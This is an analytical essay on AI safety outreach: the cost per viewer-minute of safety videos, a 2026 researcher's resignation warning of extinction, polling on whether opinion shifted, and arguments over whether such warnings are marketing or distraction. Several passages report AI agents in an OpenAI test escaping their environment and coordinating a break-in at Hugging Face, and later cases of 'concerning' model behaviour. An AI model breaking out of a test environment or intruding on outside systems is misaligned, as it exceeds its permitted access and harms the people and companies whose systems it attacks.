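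### Minutes per dollar

Donors who pay for this work want to know which channels deserve the money. Chen and Abramovitch (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to work it out. GiveWell is an organisation that compares charities by how much good they do per dollar, mostly in global health, and Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen wanted something similar for AI safety, starting with YouTube. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

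views × length in minutes × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

Dividing this by the cost in dollars gives a channel's score. The first three terms add up to the time that people spent watching. The other three are judgements by whoever does the scoring:

- *Audience* is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population and higher for someone more influential. Most scores should fall between 1 and 10.
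- *Fidelity* compares a minute of the video with a minute by Robert Miles, a long-established maker of AI safety videos. If a donor would swap two minutes of the video for one of his, it scores 0.5.
- *Alignment* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the donor agrees with the message. A donor who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and values a call for a pause half as much, would give the pause video 0.5.

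*Writing Doom*, a 27-minute drama about superintelligence by the film-maker Suzy Shepherd, won a $20,000 prize from the Future of Life Institute and has had about 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, people spent 507,000 × 27 × ⅓ = 4,563,000 minutes watching. That is about 228 viewer-minutes, or nearly four hours, per dollar of prize money, before any adjustment for quality.

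Two of those numbers are uncertain. The institute paid $20,000, but the film may have cost Shepherd less than that in cash, or more if her own time is included. The assumption that viewers watch a third of a video is Chen and Abramovitch's default, based on conversations with creators. One creator replied that, on average, viewers watched about 40% of a good 12-minute video of his but only 12% of his most popular podcasts.

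| Full cost of the film | 12% watched | One third watched | 40% watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 164 | 456 | 548 |
| $20,000 | 82 | 228 | 274 |
| $40,000 | 41 | 114 | 137 |

The highest result is 13 times the lowest, even though none of the assumptions is absurd. Nobody could make even this rough an estimate for the SciShow episode without knowing what ControlAI paid.

Errors in the data can be just as large. The same creator found that his short clips had scored 18 in the ranking, and calculated that the score should have been 389 with the right viewing figures and costs. Abramovitch stood by his cost estimate, because he counts a creator's unpaid weeks at the salary the creator later asks for. That is sensible, since otherwise anyone could look cheap by working free for a while. The creator also pointed out that the 17 million views listed for a Future of Life Institute podcast were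 for the institute's whole channel, and that the podcast itself had had about a million.

Chen and Abramovitch estimate that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. They compare this with about eight viewer-minutes per dollar for YouTube advertising and about ten for paying people the world's average income to watch. Only the channels' figures include quality multipliers, so the difference in actual viewing time may be much smaller. For example, a channel whose multipliers come to 10 needs only 15 actual minutes per dollar to score 150. Those 15 minutes are about twice the figure for advertising, while the score of 150 is nearly 20 times that figure.

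### Who was watching?

The multipliers matter even more when judging whether the general public is being persuaded. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers came to mind, and everyone named Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of him. The ranking therefore gave his audience a score of 12, against 4 for Rational Animations, a channel that makes animated explainers and had the most views. This is a good reason to favour Miles when the aim is to recruit researchers. But the scores would mislead donors who want to reach people like Denise, the pharmacy manager in Ohio, because she would score close to 1 and a student who already reads about AI safety would score far more.

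If Denise watches nine minutes of the SciShow episode, she adds nine minutes to the total whether she ends up alarmed, bored or annoyed with Green for taking the money. Persuasion enters the formula only as far as a donor guesses at it through the fidelity score. The formula also counts nine minutes from a newcomer the same as nine minutes from someone who has already watched six videos on the subject.

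This second problem is probably common. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, a reply by the creator who had corrected the data, notes that people who watch AI safety videos tend to subscribe to all the channels. Ten channels with 100,000 viewers each may therefore have reached far fewer than a million people. ControlAI says its partner creators have more than 20 million subscribers in total, but that figure may also count some people more than once, and many subscribers skip any given video.

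One commentator argued that a viewer's hundredth minute probably matters much less than the first. Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone has ever taken action because of a one-minute clip. Both could be right, since the first half-hour may have more effect than the first minute, while the hundredth hour may add almost nothing.

### From watching to writing

The same reply proposes counting what viewers do instead of how long they watch. Its main evidence is "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", a video by Siliconversations, which was then a little-known channel. The video was almost entirely about the trick, which was to email a politician using ControlAI's tool. It produced more than 2,000 emails from no more than 80,000 views, or at least 25 emails per 1,000 views.

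Rational Animations also made a video with ControlAI. It had 1.4 million views, about 18 times as many as the other video, but apparently led to many fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails, the other video's total, would have been only about 1.4 per 1,000 views. This comparison is based on conversations with the people involved, not published counts, and the two audiences may have differed. People who click on a title about AI killing them may already be worried about it, whereas many Rational Animations viewers may simply enjoy the cartoons.

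The SciShow episode would have produced about 45,000 emails at the Siliconversations rate, but around 2,600 at the highest rate Rational Animations could have achieved. The lower figure seems closer to the truth because SciShow, like Rational Animations, gave a general explanation with a request at the end.

One person can also send several emails. ControlAI's overall totals work out at about five messages for each person who used its tools. If that average held for Siliconversations, roughly 400 people sent the 2,000 emails, or one person for every 200 views. That is still impressive for a YouTube video, but it is a fifth of the headline rate.

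Counting emails would also undervalue some videos. A teenager who sees *Writing Doom* might choose a different degree because of it, and no one would find out for years. Donors could still learn more at little cost. ControlAI could give each creator a separate link and publish how many people used each one. To measure persuasion, it could randomly assign a few thousand people to watch either the SciShow episode or an unrelated one, then ask both groups the same questions about AI a month later.

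## Did the insider warnings and incidents of 2026 change opinion?

In the summer of 2026 the extinction warning reached far more people than any campaign had. Yet Americans' views of AI changed little, judging by the few questions that pollsters asked in the same words before and after. A break-in by AI agents in July and a researcher's resignation in September drew most of the attention.

### The break-in

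Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, disclosed a break-in to its systems on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), which it had been testing, were probably responsible. Both dates come from OpenAI's August technical report. Neither company knew at first, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

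The public learned about the attack in stages. That same month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own. In late August outside investigators published their findings, and AFP reported in its headline that nearly 700 agents had coordinated the attack. The story was frightening, but it was about computer security, and Reuters was still citing it that way in late September. Most people had also never heard of the company that was attacked.

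According to *Τζέικομπ Κόξον*, a profile on the Greek news site Newsit, the year's worrying developments caught the public's attention only after someone tied them together.

### The resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that the two companies were "gambling with our lives".

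Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he added that current models pose no such threat and that Anthropic has no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. The next evening, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied "Wow. Oh my god", according to the British magazine Prospect.

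Coxon was more careful in interviews than in the thread. He told CNN that today's models carry no risk of extinction and called incidents like the Hugging Face attack "warning shots". He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. Far fewer people will have seen these qualifications than the original line.

The thread had about 171 million views within a week, according to the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức (*Cựu chuyên gia Anthropic cảnh báo rủi ro AI trước năm 2030*). That is about 95 times as many as the SciShow episode that ControlAI paid for, but the two counts aren't equivalent. X records a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, and many of those people will have scrolled past.

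### Why this thread?

Almost nothing in Coxon's post was new. In a Fortune article, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts at least four earlier departures or mass statements since 2023. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", and his post reached about a million views in two days. Forlini (2026), also in Fortune, reported that Coxon's had passed 150 million after roughly the same time.

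Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity when he quit, but that can't explain why his thread spread so widely, because the thread already had more than 115 million views when Axios broke the news. Until then readers knew only that he had quit, as Hinton, Leike and Sharma had also done. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that he had left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI. Giving up money is good evidence that he means what he says, though it doesn't make him right.

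More unusually, people who had not quit supported him. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, echoed his account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, described the pace of development as "frankly terrifying", according to Common Dreams. It is harder for a company to dismiss a former employee as disgruntled when its own head of alignment research agrees with him. Distrust of the industry may also have made the public more receptive to an employee who accused its leaders of recklessness. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

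Hubinger's estimate probably changed opinion less, because the typical participant in AI Impacts' polls already put the risk of extinction or disempowerment about that high before reading any argument. People may still have been surprised to hear it from someone who works at the company.

A second explanation is that the incidents had made loss of control easier to imagine. Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that such problems are moving from hypothesis to reality. Lichtenberg puts more weight on a third explanation, the backlash against data centres, which gave the warning an audience already annoyed with the industry. Hinton had no such audience in 2023. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also thinks disputes over data centres and jobs are building support for regulation.

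Earlier episodes suggest that the incidents and the backlash were not enough to explain the uproar over Coxon's warning. The employees' letter in July came after the models' escape from their test environment and in the middle of the data-centre backlash. Its signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, all far more senior than Coxon, yet it caused no comparable uproar. Sharma's post appeared just as opposition to data centres was becoming a majority view, but it got less attention than Leike's. The wording may have mattered. The letter's phrase "deliberately pacing" sounds managerial, and Sharma's "the world is in peril" is vague, whereas Coxon said who would die and by when.

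Coxon decided alone to leave, then asked friends in the AI safety community for advice. They rushed to share his posts, and journalists brought him to a wider audience. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* describes him going from obscurity to prominence "literally overnight". The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet hostile to the warnings, lists Variety, Time, NBC News and Fox among those that covered him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) covered the reaction itself, reporting an "online panic" among people who had just discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of extinction.

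Lichtenberg compares this to an availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more they hear it, so more of them repeat it. A cascade can spread true or false claims, and something as trivial as the hour of posting can start one. If chance played a large part, there may be no full explanation of why Coxon succeeded where Sharma failed, and campaigners who copy his methods can't count on an audience like his.

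### The same question, before and after

It is easier to show that people paid attention than that they changed their minds. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. People exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but the story had clearly spread well beyond X.

To find out whether the warnings and incidents changed opinion, we need polls that asked the same questions in the same words before and after the summer. We also need to allow for sampling error in both polls, which makes the margin of error on a change larger than the margin on either poll. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) gives a margin of 3.3 points for Quinnipiac's March survey. If Quinnipiac's September survey had the same margin, the margin on the difference is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about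 4.7 points.

Reuters/Ipsos and the University of Massachusetts Amherst also asked some questions more than once. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) asked 1,000 people how well Donald Trump was handling AI.

| Pollster and answer | Period in 2026 | Change | Approximate margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | March to September | −2 points | ±4.7 |
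| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times: AI is having a negative impact on society | August to September | +3 points | ±3.8 |
| UMass Poll: Trump has handled AI poorly | March to September | +7 points | ±4.4 |

The last two margins are calculated on the assumption that the earlier samples were as large as the later ones and that both were simple random samples. The true margins are probably a little wider.

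Quinnipiac's result is the most informative because one of its two surveys came before both the break-in and the thread, and the other came after both. The share of people who expect AI to harm them day to day could have changed by anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three, which rules out a large increase. But this is an imperfect test of whether an extinction warning persuaded people. Denise could come to believe everything in Coxon's thread and still say that AI does more good than harm in her daily life, because it saves her an hour of paperwork at the pharmacy.

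The Reuters/Ipsos change covers a shorter period. The August poll came after news of the break-in, so the three-point rise can reflect only later events, and it is small enough to be chance. The UMass change is large enough to be real, but it measures opinion of Trump, and voters who had soured on him over prices might rate him lower on AI too. UMass also published its poll only six days after the thread, so some or all of the interviews may have come before it.

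YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) points the other way, as its title suggests. In that poll, conducted from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The party gap may help explain why overall figures barely move. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity had risen by 19 points since 2023, while the share of conservatives had fallen by one. The rise among liberals took place over three years, so the comparison can't show how much of it happened in the summer of 2026.

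Some of the souring clearly came earlier. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose by eight points in a year, and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* covered that result in July, well before anyone had heard of Coxon. When Pew Research Center (2026) last asked, between 22 and 28 June, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI was up two points on 2025, which only returned it to its 2023 level. Pew's next survey will allow a proper before-and-after comparison.

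Comparing answers to different poll questions can wrongly suggest that fear of AI rose or fell. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of registered voters thought in late May and early June that AI was likely to cause human extinction. In mid-September, 63% of adults in a Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). This doesn't show that fear more than doubled, because a person can see a moderate risk of something she thinks unlikely. Quinnipiac found that 80% of people were concerned about AI in March, and that 73% were concerned about AI threatening human survival in September. Those results don't show a seven-point fall in fear, since people can worry about AI without worrying that it will kill them.

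For the same reason, the September polls by CBS News and AP-NORC show what people thought after the thread, but not whether opinion had changed.

### Everything at once

Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to Coxon. Suppose Denise ranks AI eighth among her concerns in June and third at the end of September. In between, she has heard about the break-in and seen Coxon on television. Her electricity bill has gone up, and a neighbour blames the new data centre. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slowdown, and the heads of two rival companies have agreed with him. OpenAI has disclosed six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, which PBS News covered in *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). The Associated Press has reported that OpenAI paused training its latest models. King Charles has warned of an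 existential risk. A poll would show the change in Denise's ranking but not the cause, which she might not know either.

The midterm election campaign makes this worse, because candidates were repeating the warnings while pollsters measured their effect. William Lawrence won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan in August, partly by campaigning on fears about data centres. Two days after Coxon's thread, he released a video that borrowed its phrase "gambling with our lives" and called for a pause on AI models and data centres. By the end of the month, 71% of respondents preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Some of them may have been agreeing with the party they already supported.

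Some apparent effects of the thread came before it. Sanders and Casar had already announced their bill to ban superintelligence. Data for Progress published its poll on that bill one day after Coxon resigned, so almost all of its interviews must have come before most people knew his name. The thread more plausibly prompted the reaction of politicians. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty.

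Researchers could still separate some of these causes. If a large survey was under way on 8 September, they could compare people interviewed on the 7th with people interviewed on the 9th. Both groups had lived through the break-in and the campaign, but only the second could have seen the thread. A British survey would also help, because people in Britain heard Coxon's warning but had no midterm election.

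### How long alarm lasts

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden harm, such as an oil spill, that pushes an issue onto the public agenda. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) describes such events as sudden and uncommon, with actual or potential harm concentrated in a particular place or group, and says that the public and policymakers learn of them at nearly the same time. The break-in fits only partly, because the news came out over six weeks and the harm was hard to see. Coxon's resignation did not harm the public, but it gave people a person and a date to associate with the earlier events.

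This research doesn't establish how many weeks such attention usually lasts. Anthony Downs, in "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), argued that the American public rarely concentrates on one domestic problem for long, even when it remains unsolved. People are alarmed and enthusiastic at first, then realise how much they would have to give up to solve the problem, then grow bored or discouraged, and another issue replaces it.

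Concern about AI has already faded once. In early April 2023, less than two weeks after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about the possibility of AI ending the human race. Concern was three points lower when YouGov (2023) asked again in November. By the end of 2024 it was ten points below the April level, according to figures from MarketingProfs, a marketing publisher. Nobody had shown AI to be safe, and the models had become far more capable. YouGov reported that concern began rising again between March and June 2025, more than a year before the break-in. No matching survey was done before the letter, so we can't tell how much of the April 2023 figure was a temporary spike, but the later fall is too large to be sampling error.

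Downs's account also suggests why Coxon's warning could fade. Forlini complained that the warning left people anxious without telling them what to do, and research on fear appeals found that this omission tends to weaken frightening messages. Coxon did propose measures, including coordination between companies and a temporary ban on making models more capable, but ordinary readers can't carry out either of these. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press in an article carried by the Los Angeles Times that people relate to the film in which robots kill everybody. His own main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

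The alarm of 2026 may last longer than that of 2023 because the companies keep disclosing new incidents and because data centres remain after news coverage fades. In Jain's survey in early June, only 6% of registered voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought it likely to cause extinction but did not name it. Asking the same question in the summer of 2027, after the election and with Coxon no longer on television every night, would show whether any of those voters had moved AI into their top two.

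## Are extinction warnings a sales pitch or a distraction?

Critics say extinction warnings advertise AI companies' products, help those companies shape their own regulation, and draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. The evidence for the first two claims is thinner than the critics suggest. On the third, experiments have found no consistent sign that extinction stories make individuals care less about present harms, but nobody has run a comparable test on newspapers, regulators or funders.

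Critics who mock extinction warnings may still want much stricter rules for AI, and many of them dislike AI companies at least as much as the campaigners do. Pull the Plug, a British group whose website invites visitors to march "against the machines", published one of the angriest attacks on the warnings, *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026). Jones mocks Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger for offering round numbers without evidence, but he also calls the threat from AI "very real", and his examples include rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking infrastructure.

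### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". For example, a critic who claims that an app has taken control of teenagers' minds has accepted its maker's boast about how well it influences people and is repeating it to a new audience. She needn't be lying or working for the company.

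Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), an essay by the British writer Richard Seymour, applies the sales-pitch argument to Coxon and Hubinger. Seymour first attacks the theory behind their warning. Engineers may say that a model has a "goal" when they mean only that training has produced a regular pattern in its output. In his view, people who warn of extinction then treat this pattern as a real cause inside the machine, able to generate further goals such as avoiding being switched off. He thinks a language model no more has internal goals than a thermostat does. This objection concerns whether the predictions are correct, which is a separate question from whether they help sell anything.

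Seymour then explains why people would build something they expect to be so dangerous: "The risk is the justification." They reason that if somebody is going to build it anyway, conscientious people had better get there before reckless ones. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. According to Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Seymour had been blunter on X, calling AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and the industry's talk of it "a PR game". The essay's version is easier to defend, because people can feed hype while sincerely believing their own warnings.

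Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, makes the commercial argument more directly in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar share listings. He argues that companies worth that much need to be selling something extraordinarily powerful, and that an AI capable of wiping out civilisation could presumably also handle routine work such as answering email. He doesn't think this makes the danger false. Paris Marx, who presents the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, is more doubtful about the danger. In an essay that the news site Zeteo paired with one by Nate Soares, Marx urges readers not to trust the industry's account of where its technology is heading.

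Some company documents seem to exaggerate. AI companies publish "system cards", which describe how a model was trained and what went wrong in testing. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines an alarming story in OpenAI's card for GPT-4. The card left out the prompts and human interventions that had helped to produce the story, which public speakers then repeated. OpenAI published the card voluntarily, and the article suggests that such stories are better advertising than any a company could buy.

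Almost anyone who talks about AI could face the same accusation. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that protesting against "AI" as if it were a single agent also reinforces corporate hype, because the word covers too many different things. On that view, such protests are criti-hype too.

### Who warns, and who gains?

The companies with the most AI to sell have mostly not issued extinction warnings, although they would have the most reason to if the warnings were advertising. Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told WIRED the same year that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. In the two years after ChatGPT's release, Nvidia's market value rose from $421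 billion to $3.4 trillion. The company evidently didn't need to issue warnings, though it may have benefited from other people's.

The sales-pitch charge better fits the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who did sign the 2023 sentence on extinction risk. But the timing of Sam Altman's statements doesn't fit it well. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, when OpenAI had a popular product and billions of dollars from Microsoft, he was saying "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." If he had been using fear to sell ChatGPT, his warnings would probably have grown stronger after its release. He has since described the risk as big enough to take seriously, according to *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026).

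The early warnings may have helped OpenAI attract researchers and donors. As Seymour points out, fear of what AI might do was part of the case for founding a rival to DeepMind, which Google had bought. People who shared that fear had a reason to join the rival or fund it. That benefit supports his point about justification, but it doesn't show that the warnings sell chatbots.

Many people who warn of extinction have little or nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak more freely. Phillips, writing in the same socialist magazine a day after Seymour, also lists independent academics, regulators and whistleblowers among those giving warnings. In a 2023 survey of about 800 published AI researchers, which Smith reproduces, roughly a third put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more. Some of them have probably worked for AI companies, but answering a survey does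 little to promote a product.

Critics also point to the money that followed the warnings. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* complains that companies like Anthropic warn of disaster and then take in tens of billions of dollars. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, considers this the simpler explanation. Showing that the warnings themselves raised money would require comparing investors who had heard them with similar investors who hadn't, and no such study seems to exist.

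Serazio's own research hints that companies don't think fear sells AI to the public. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI, and the themes he found included efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials advertise AI for tasks such as organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. He could reply that predictions of doom are meant for investors. That is possible, but he would still be conceding the point about the public.

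An extinction warning claims that AI will be immensely powerful and that its makers may be unable to control it, and only the first claim helps sell AI. An army might pay more for a missile because it can destroy a city, but not because it might pick its own target. If a software company told Denise, the pharmacy manager in Ohio, that its prescription checker was brilliant but might stop following instructions, she would buy a different one. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He means to show that such statements are absurd, but his example also shows why few companies would choose them as advertising.

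Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, argues that if the warnings are marketing, they have failed badly. Politicians have responded to them with calls for hearings and pauses, just when the companies need rapid growth to justify their valuations before going public. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* describes founders who seem baffled that people took them at their word. Withholding a product is also an expensive way to promote it, and Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* notes that OpenAI has declined to release a finished model because of safety concerns.

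The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* suggests that a slowdown could benefit some companies by giving them more time to make profits before they list on the stock market. This might be true of a company that can keep selling its existing models while spending less on training new ones. But if a critic treats both racing ahead and slowing down as proof of greed, nothing a company does could count as evidence against that view.

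The charge that extinction warnings are marketing is partly right. The warnings probably make AI seem more powerful, and a reputation for taking danger seriously may help companies recruit. Exaggeration can also do harm. The caption to Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that overstated claims about AI have encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that companies profit on balance from telling people their product might kill them.

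### Convenient and true

Even if the warnings were profitable, they could still be true. Smoke alarm companies profit when people fear house fires, and fires still kill people. A motive to give a warning is a reason to trust it less, and we can estimate how much less.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and an executive warns you that it is. You believe the warning helps his company so much that there would be an 80% chance of him giving it if the danger was real, and the same chance if it wasn't. Out of 100 possible worlds, he warns you in eight of the 10 dangerous ones and 72 of the 90 safe ones. AI is dangerous in eight of the 80 worlds where he warns you, which is 10%, so your estimate should stay the same. His self-interest makes the warning uninformative, but it doesn't give you a reason to think the danger is smaller.

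Now suppose the warning comes from an employee who will lose money by speaking. You think she would be 40% likely to speak up if the danger were real and 10% likely if it weren't. She warns you in 4 of the 10 dangerous worlds and 9 of the 90 safe ones, so your estimate should rise to 4 in 13, or about 31%. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters so much who is speaking.

Coxon falls somewhere between the two. He gave up Anthropic shares, but Big Technology points out that people who denounce AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. His most quoted claim is about what the people building AI believe. He spent three years in two laboratories, which makes him a good witness to their beliefs but a weaker one on whether they are right.

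Both sides use the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Jones says that repeated predictions of disaster have left the public unsure what to believe, which would be a serious harm even if some of the predictions were sound. Phillips reminds his fellow socialists that the wolf in the story is real. He concedes that earlier panics, such as the one over nanotechnology, came to nothing, and that suspicion of Silicon Valley is reasonable. But he argues that being suspicious of the people who give the warnings is no substitute for looking at the evidence.

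### Writing their own rules

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to suit themselves, for instance by shutting out smaller rivals. Critics describe two forms, which would lead companies to lobby for opposite things. Jones suspects AI companies of seeking laws that raise costs for their competitors, and links to an article about Anthropic's efforts to get American states to regulate AI faster. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode thinks stories about extinction frighten lawmakers into passing laws that free the companies from oversight.

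The best evidence for Jones's version comes from May 2023, when Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency to license the most capable models. A company with a large legal department can get a licence more easily. But OpenAI apparently supported regulation in general more than it supported specific rules. A month after the hearing, TIME reported that the company had lobbied European officials to soften their draft AI law, partly so that general-purpose systems like its own wouldn't automatically count as high-risk.

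A clearer test came in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which exempted nearly all small companies. Of the three companies whose heads had signed the extinction sentence the year before, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Meta also opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. If OpenAI and Google had issued warnings to get binding safety rules, they passed up a good opportunity to get them.

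Their opposition doesn't clear them completely. A company might reject a bill that puts most of the burden on large developers and still welcome a licensing system that keeps small ones out. Bode's version also has some support. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, which would have meant less oversight. But OpenAI's main argument was competition with China. The extinction warning would have been an odd argument for less oversight, since it points towards more control.

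Anthropic is the harder case, because it both warns of the danger and asks for rules. In 2025 it endorsed another Californian bill, SB 53, which the state enacted. Super PACs funded partly by its rivals say that safety campaigners' rules would favour Anthropic. The suspicion is fair, because rules that match what a company already does are cheaper for that company than for its rivals. But SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it would do little to shut out start-ups, though it might still inconvenience Meta more than Anthropic.

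None of this applies well to the demand for a ban, because no leading company could build its next model under the training ceiling that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares propose. A conditional ban could favour big companies if they alone could afford to prove their systems safe, so the wording of the conditions would deserve close attention. Voters can better judge whether a particular bill amounts to regulatory capture by asking who has to comply with it and who lobbied for it than by asking who fears AI.

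### Present harms

The oldest of the three charges is that talk of extinction distracts people from what AI is doing now. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the BBC in May 2026 that companies say "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental destruction and exploited workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, makes a similar argument. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates risk, criticises the editorial as too dismissive.

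Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of Seymour's essay, lists the problems he thinks extinction warnings hide. Employers can use the threat of automation to hold down wages even where machines can't yet do the work. Data centres consume water and energy, and may become useless if the investment boom ends. Criminals can use badly protected systems for fraud and blackmail. He also attributes the July attack on Hugging Face to human decisions, since OpenAI had given its agents tools and relaxed their restrictions before they broke in.

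The Contrarian borrows a term from the writer Dan Davies and calls superintelligence an "accountability sink", something everyone can blame. Discussing what AI might decide to do draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do. Some warnings may have this effect, but Coxon's seems to be a bad example because he blamed two named companies.

If extinction stories distract people, those who have just read some should care less about present harms than those who haven't. Hoes and Gilardi designed the three experiments on extinction headlines to test this. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 British people for the second in May, and another 4,800 Americans for the third in June. Besides asking about catastrophe, they asked whether AI could cause present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, how likely those harms were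 within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table compares people who read five extinction headlines with those who read none.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Corrected P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| The same | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
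| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Researchers conventionally treat a result with a P value below 0.05 as unlikely to be chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few would probably have looked significant by luck, so the correction adjusts for that number.

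Six of the seven effects are positive, so extinction stories, if anything, made people slightly more worried about present harms. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, about 5% of the scale, which only just misses significance. It suggests that present harms can seem smaller when compared with extinction. The third experiment, which had more participants and asked each to rate more statements, didn't reproduce the fall. But none of its participants were British, so British readers may react differently.

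The third experiment found no significant effect, but that doesn't prove there was none. Based on a calculation from its uncorrected P values, a drop of more than about 0.2 points on any of its ten-point scales is unlikely. Participants also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

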